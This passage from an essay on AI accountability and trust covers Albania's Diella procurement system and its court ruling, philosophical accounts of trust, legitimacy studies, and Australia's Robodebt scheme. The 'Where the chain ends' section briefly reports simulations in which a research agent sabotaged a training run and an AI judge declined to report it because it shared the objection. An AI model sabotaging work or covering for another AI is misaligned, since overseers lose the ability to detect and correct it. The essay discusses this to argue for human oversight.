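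Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if something went wrong. A Facebook user quoted by Tirana Times predicted that "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, but this only partly answered the question, because someone can be responsible for installing a system without having to answer for each contract it awards. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), the government never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

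Rama has said he is not handing over the whole process. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that when he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he promised that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". Losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand, but he did not say who would have to reconsider an award if they found a mistake.

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a platform without legal personality, an instrument for processing procurement data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Diella had never become a member of the Council of Ministers. The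 court held that using AI cannot transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official the law empowers. It also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors want lawmakers to treat some advanced AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because of the power these systems have in practice. The Albanian court considered only who holds power in law. Its approach keeps a human official answerable however influential the software becomes, but that official may be unable to explain the decisions. The Australian clauses that nominate an official have the same weakness.

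The court found that it could not review the request on the grounds available, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains, so it did not rule that the appointment was constitutional. The decree concerned one prime minister and set no general rule, the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of other institutions, and Diella was not an official whose eligibility the court could examine. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The opposition therefore obtained a clear statement of who must answer for AI decisions, but no ruling on whether the president could assign responsibility for a "virtual minister" by decree.

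Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. According to ABC Color, they allege that AKSHI officials took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, with contracts worth tens of millions of euros. Prosecutors charged two businessmen and the agency's director-general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, who was placed under house arrest. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella for the alleged fraud. The case shows in practice whom the police would arrest. It also shows why an impartial machine would not be enough, because the people who write its criteria and maintain its data could still favour a bidder.

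Diella's role remained small a year after the announcement. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that what the system did in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were only just finished. Later that month Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). On Kashta's account, officials were presumably still awarding the contracts, and a losing bidder would have had to complain to them.

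## Trust in institutions that decide with AI

A company that loses a tender in Albania cannot easily find out whether the evaluation was fair, and most people cannot check how a lender or benefits agency reached a decision about them. They have to decide how far to trust the institution. Its use of AI complicates that decision because trusting an institution is different from relying on a machine to work.

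### Relying, trusting and deserving trust

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people from relying on their habits. Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. To trust someone, on Baier's account, is to rely on their good will, accepting that they could harm you but not expecting them to. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that most later writers ignore the possibility of being let down without being betrayed, and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. But Air Canada let Jake Moffatt down when its chatbot gave him wrong advice, even if nobody there meant him any harm.

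People can keep relying on others they no longer trust. In Baier's example, somebody has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers who have no other shop may keep buying there because they expect new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They are relying on other people's fear, even if those people still wish them harm.

Good will is not enough to deserve trust. Baier imagines a well-meaning babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it, though nobody entrusted him with the decoration. Trusting someone usually gives them some discretion, and they have to recognise its limits.

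The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long complained that public debate concentrates on trust and neglects *trustworthiness*, which is whether someone deserves it. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. The poll gave no evidence about how truthful either group was. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions of dollars while he was running a fraud. Some parents distrusted the measles vaccine and put their children at greater risk by refusing it. An institution should therefore aim for trust that people have good reason to give, which sometimes means being trusted less.

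*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) recommends judging whether an institution deserves trust by looking for honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. A lender may be competent at predicting defaults but dishonest about how it does so. O'Neill thinks accountability can give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence for judging them. That evidence is often too technical to help the people who need it.

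In the lecture she also suggested that trust had declined during decades of stricter accountability. By 2017 she said that opinion polls showed little recent change in trust. The evidence that accountability reduces trust is therefore weak, and in her view a fall in trust would not show that institutions had become less trustworthy.

### Can anyone trust an AI system?

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this is a mistake. According to the paper, when we trust someone to do something, we are confident that they will do it, believe they are competent, and are vulnerable if it goes wrong. They could also betray us, and we expect them to act from good will or from a commitment to what they ought to do.

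An AI system can meet the first three conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident in its driving and is vulnerable to it. But the car feels no good will, and nobody can hold it responsible, so Ryan concludes that it cannot betray her. An AI system would satisfy theories that treat trust as only a prediction that someone will perform, but Ryan replies that these theories describe reliance. He borrows an example of an employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

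*Keep trusting!* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) explains that on such views it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system is trustworthy, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. These views therefore do not imply that AI systems are untrustworthy in the way a liar is.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, object that machines are subject to norms because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and a diagnostic system ought to find tumours. They think a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what it is for, in the way its designers intended. They also doubt that betrayal separates people from machines. If a colleague brings extra sandwiches every day, you may predict that he will do it tomorrow, but you have no right to expect it of him. If trust differs from reliance in that a norm supports the expectation, a machine's function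 could supply that norm. Kelp and Simion also worry that patients may die unnecessarily if they refuse to trust AI systems, some of which already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do.

Kelp and Simion are right that people can have more than a statistical expectation of a machine. But a heart that fails has not wronged its owner, and she cannot demand an explanation from it, because the norm only defines what counts as a defect. The person affected might also reject the system's function. Kelp and Simion accept that a video recommendation system can be trustworthy at keeping people watching even if it spreads conspiracy theories. A lending system designed to minimise the lender's losses could be trustworthy in the same sense, but that would not reassure the woman with the medical bankruptcy.

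Part of this disagreement is about the word "trust". Zanotti and colleagues propose to keep using it for AI systems, but to mean a different relation from trust between people, one that takes into account the values designers build into a system. That seems harmless as long as nobody uses it to shift responsibility from the company to its product, which is what Ryan mainly fears. He says that users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms to work but trust the company, so if an algorithm harms them, the company has breached that trust.

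### Trusting strangers through institutions

A patient may meet her anaesthetist ten minutes before he puts her to sleep. She knows nothing about his character, but she knows that he has a licence, that the hospital checked his qualifications and that a tribunal could end his career. DeBardeleben observes that people's confidence in a doctor is partly confidence in the profession and the hospital, and that their confidence in a pilot depends on the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents. These institutions exist partly because the judgment of individual doctors and pilots is unreliable.

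Some of this carries over to AI systems. Engineers can test a system before it starts work, and investigators can study its failures. But the threat of losing a licence does not deter the system. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry, and he would make up for it with *structural trust*. He defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty after assessing and limiting the risk. For an AI system, the limits come from the arrangements around it, which restrict its authority and let people see, review and reverse its actions.

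The lender could apply this by letting its system decide only small loans and requiring it to pass unclear cases to an employee. The lender would keep records that the system cannot alter and a stop mechanism outside the system's control. Someone would also review the system's decisions over several months, because DeBardeleben warns that a system's authority can grow through steps that each look reasonable. He concedes that most of these controls are ordinary engineering, but he wants companies to build their responsibility into them before anything goes wrong.

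DeBardeleben acknowledges that structural trust cannot help if the company has badly underestimated the risk. It also depends on whose risk the company has limited. A lender can easily reverse a wrong refusal next month, but the applicant may already have lost the flat she needed the money for. She may therefore have little reason to trust the lender, even if these controls give it good reason to trust its system.

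### Who can penalise the makers

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) starts from the applicant's position, whereas most research on trust in AI imagines a user who examines a system and decides whether to adopt it. Members of the public usually have no such choice, and often do not know that an AI system is involved. Even an expert could not assess every system that affects her. Knowles and Richards think people therefore relate to AI as an institution, meaning the whole arrangement of rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them.

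Knowles and Richards argue that people distrust AI mainly because they see no one with the power to protect them from it. They say it would help if companies documented their systems for outside auditors, auditors agreed on what counts as evidence of fairness, and authorities publicly penalised companies and withdrew harmful systems. They also want a collection of past rulings on particular systems, similar to case law, so that regulators decide consistently.

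If companies behave well only because they fear a regulator, however, they resemble Ryan's employer and Baier's frightened poisoners. The public would be relying on the companies but trusting the regulator. This may be the most that people can sensibly hope for from a company they know nothing about, but a weak or captured regulator would undermine both the trust and the reliance.

Knowles and Richards claim that explaining to the public how AI systems work would reduce trust, because it would imply that people have to protect themselves. This is plausible for explanations of a model's internal calculations, just as few passengers want to study the autopilot before boarding a plane. It is less plausible for explanations of the rule a system applies and the reasons for that rule. Knowles and Richards value lawsuits by members of the public as a way to develop standards, and people can hardly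 challenge a rule they don't know about.

### Where the chain ends

If an AI auditor checks the lender's system and an AI regulator checks the auditor, the two may share blind spots. In the Anthropic simulations that DeBardeleben describes, an AI judge reviewed the record of the research agent that sabotaged a training run and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

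An AI system can occupy any place in a chain of oversight except the last, because even a better checker can be wrong. If nobody can correct or replace an AI regulator, everyone depends on a power that has no check on it. If somebody can, the chain continues to that person.

Human accountability also ends with people nobody can dismiss, since a minister answers to parliament and parliament answers to the voters. But voters live under the decisions they authorise and suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas an AI regulator would decide for people whose losses it does not share. Giving a future system something to lose would not solve this, because somebody would still have to be able to take it away.

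This argument does not show that people check well. Officials often keep their jobs after serious failures, and a voter has a single vote to judge hundreds of policies. Those are good reasons to let AI systems do much of the checking, but the people who can replace them need enough independent evidence to know when they should.

### What makes people accept a decision

Researchers usually study perceived legitimacy, the belief that a power is exercised rightfully, by asking people to rate invented cases. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reported two such experiments, which varied whether the judge was a human or an AI system, whether the party got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer overall. A hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and an AI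 judge that offered both could be rated as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

Unexpectedly, people preferred human judges mostly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the party could have her say, or whether the judge would understand her perspective, mattered less. If that is right, the gap could shrink as people come to believe that AI systems are accurate. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,822 participants, who trusted human judges more although they thought AI judges would be faster and cheaper. Trust in AI judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases, so the gap may last longer there.

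Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied decisions by companies. They used a factorial vignette survey, which randomly combines features in short descriptions so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately. The features were the decision's importance, the data behind it, the safeguards and the outcome.

- Good outcomes made decisions seem more legitimate.
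- Notices and impact statements, which companies commonly use, generally did not.
- The chance to appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate.
- Neither a good outcome nor an appeal could make up for the use of arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

The last result resembles the objection to England's exam grades in 2020, when pupils complained about what the model had used to grade them. Impact statements may still be useful despite the result for them, because a company that has to write one might discover a fault and fix it. That would make the company more trustworthy even if nobody trusted it more.

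A companion study of public policy, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that having a human involved made automated decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain significant errors. The same mistakes also reduced the perceived legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms. The source of the data and the rules for handling it made no difference, which suggests that people saw these decisions more as a matter of justice than of privacy.

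Other researchers have found a similar preference for human involvement in policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, and decisions made entirely by machine as the least fair. The most recent evidence is thin. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a master's-level study of Dutch local government, asked 164 people about simple and complex tasks, with and without human oversight. Participants considered automated decisions less legitimate when the task was complex and when no human oversaw it. With about 41 people in each of the four groups, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

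These experiments suggest that beliefs about accuracy, a hearing and an appeal all affect what people accept, but they do not show who has the right to decide. In one online experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of being told that the algorithm was strongly biased against certain groups. Someone who benefits from a biased system may sincerely call it fair, but her approval gives it no authority over the people it disadvantages. The effect of human involvement fits Ben Green's warning that promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system.

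People can also reject a decision that an institution is entitled to make, such as a lawful tax increase. Abiri would answer that acceptance matters in practice, because people are more willing to cooperate with a power they regard as rightful. Surveys can therefore help an agency predict whether people will comply, but the agency would have to examine its own legal powers, reasons and remedies to judge whether they should.

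### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, shows how an institution can lose trust by automating a simple calculation. Australians on certain benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefits fell as their earnings rose. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. If the numbers differed and the person could not prove what they had earned, the government could demand repayment.

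Suppose a student works from July to December for 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight and claims no benefit. From January to June she studies, claims a benefit and correctly reports that she has no income. Her annual income is $13,000, or $500 a fortnight when spread over 26 fortnights. The scheme would therefore assume that she had earned $500 in every fortnight of her studies. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above $100, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 over the 13 fortnights, even though she owed nothing.

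Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. Officials had used averaging before, but staff had usually investigated a discrepancy before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it.

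The scheme did not require machine learning, and anyone could have found the error by hand. Officials had also been warned. In 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging of this kind would not be lawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal by the government would have led to a more public ruling, but it did not appeal. The rulings helped the people who had brought those cases, but the government did not apply Carney's reasoning to everyone else, and the scheme continued.

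The Federal Court provided an effective forum in November 2019, when the government conceded that the debt Deanna Amato had challenged there was invalid. In May 2020 the government promised to refund $721 million. A class action led to a further $112 million, which the court approved in 2021. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security.

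These payments did not reveal how the scheme began or why it lasted so long. The Labor Party promised a royal commission before the 2022 election, won, and appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to lead it. She could compel witnesses and documents, so ministers and senior officials had to answer questions in public. Two mothers also gave evidence about sons who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

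Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017. She also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

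The commission's evidence led the class action's lawyers to seek more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, which averages about $1,100 across the 433,000 people. Taxpayers bear this cost, and the consequences for the officials have been much lighter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two were former department heads whom the service could no longer discipline because they had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

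Nobody tried to hold the software to account, which would have been absurd, because it performed the calculation that officials had chosen. The refunds returned people's money and the commission gave a credible account of what had happened, but neither gave people much reason to trust the next automated letter. To build that trust, Holmes recommended a clear way for people to seek review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. She also wanted a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. Knowles and Richards would welcome the experts and the auditors. The plain-language explanations matter too, because a recipient who knew that the government had averaged her income could have spotted the error herself.
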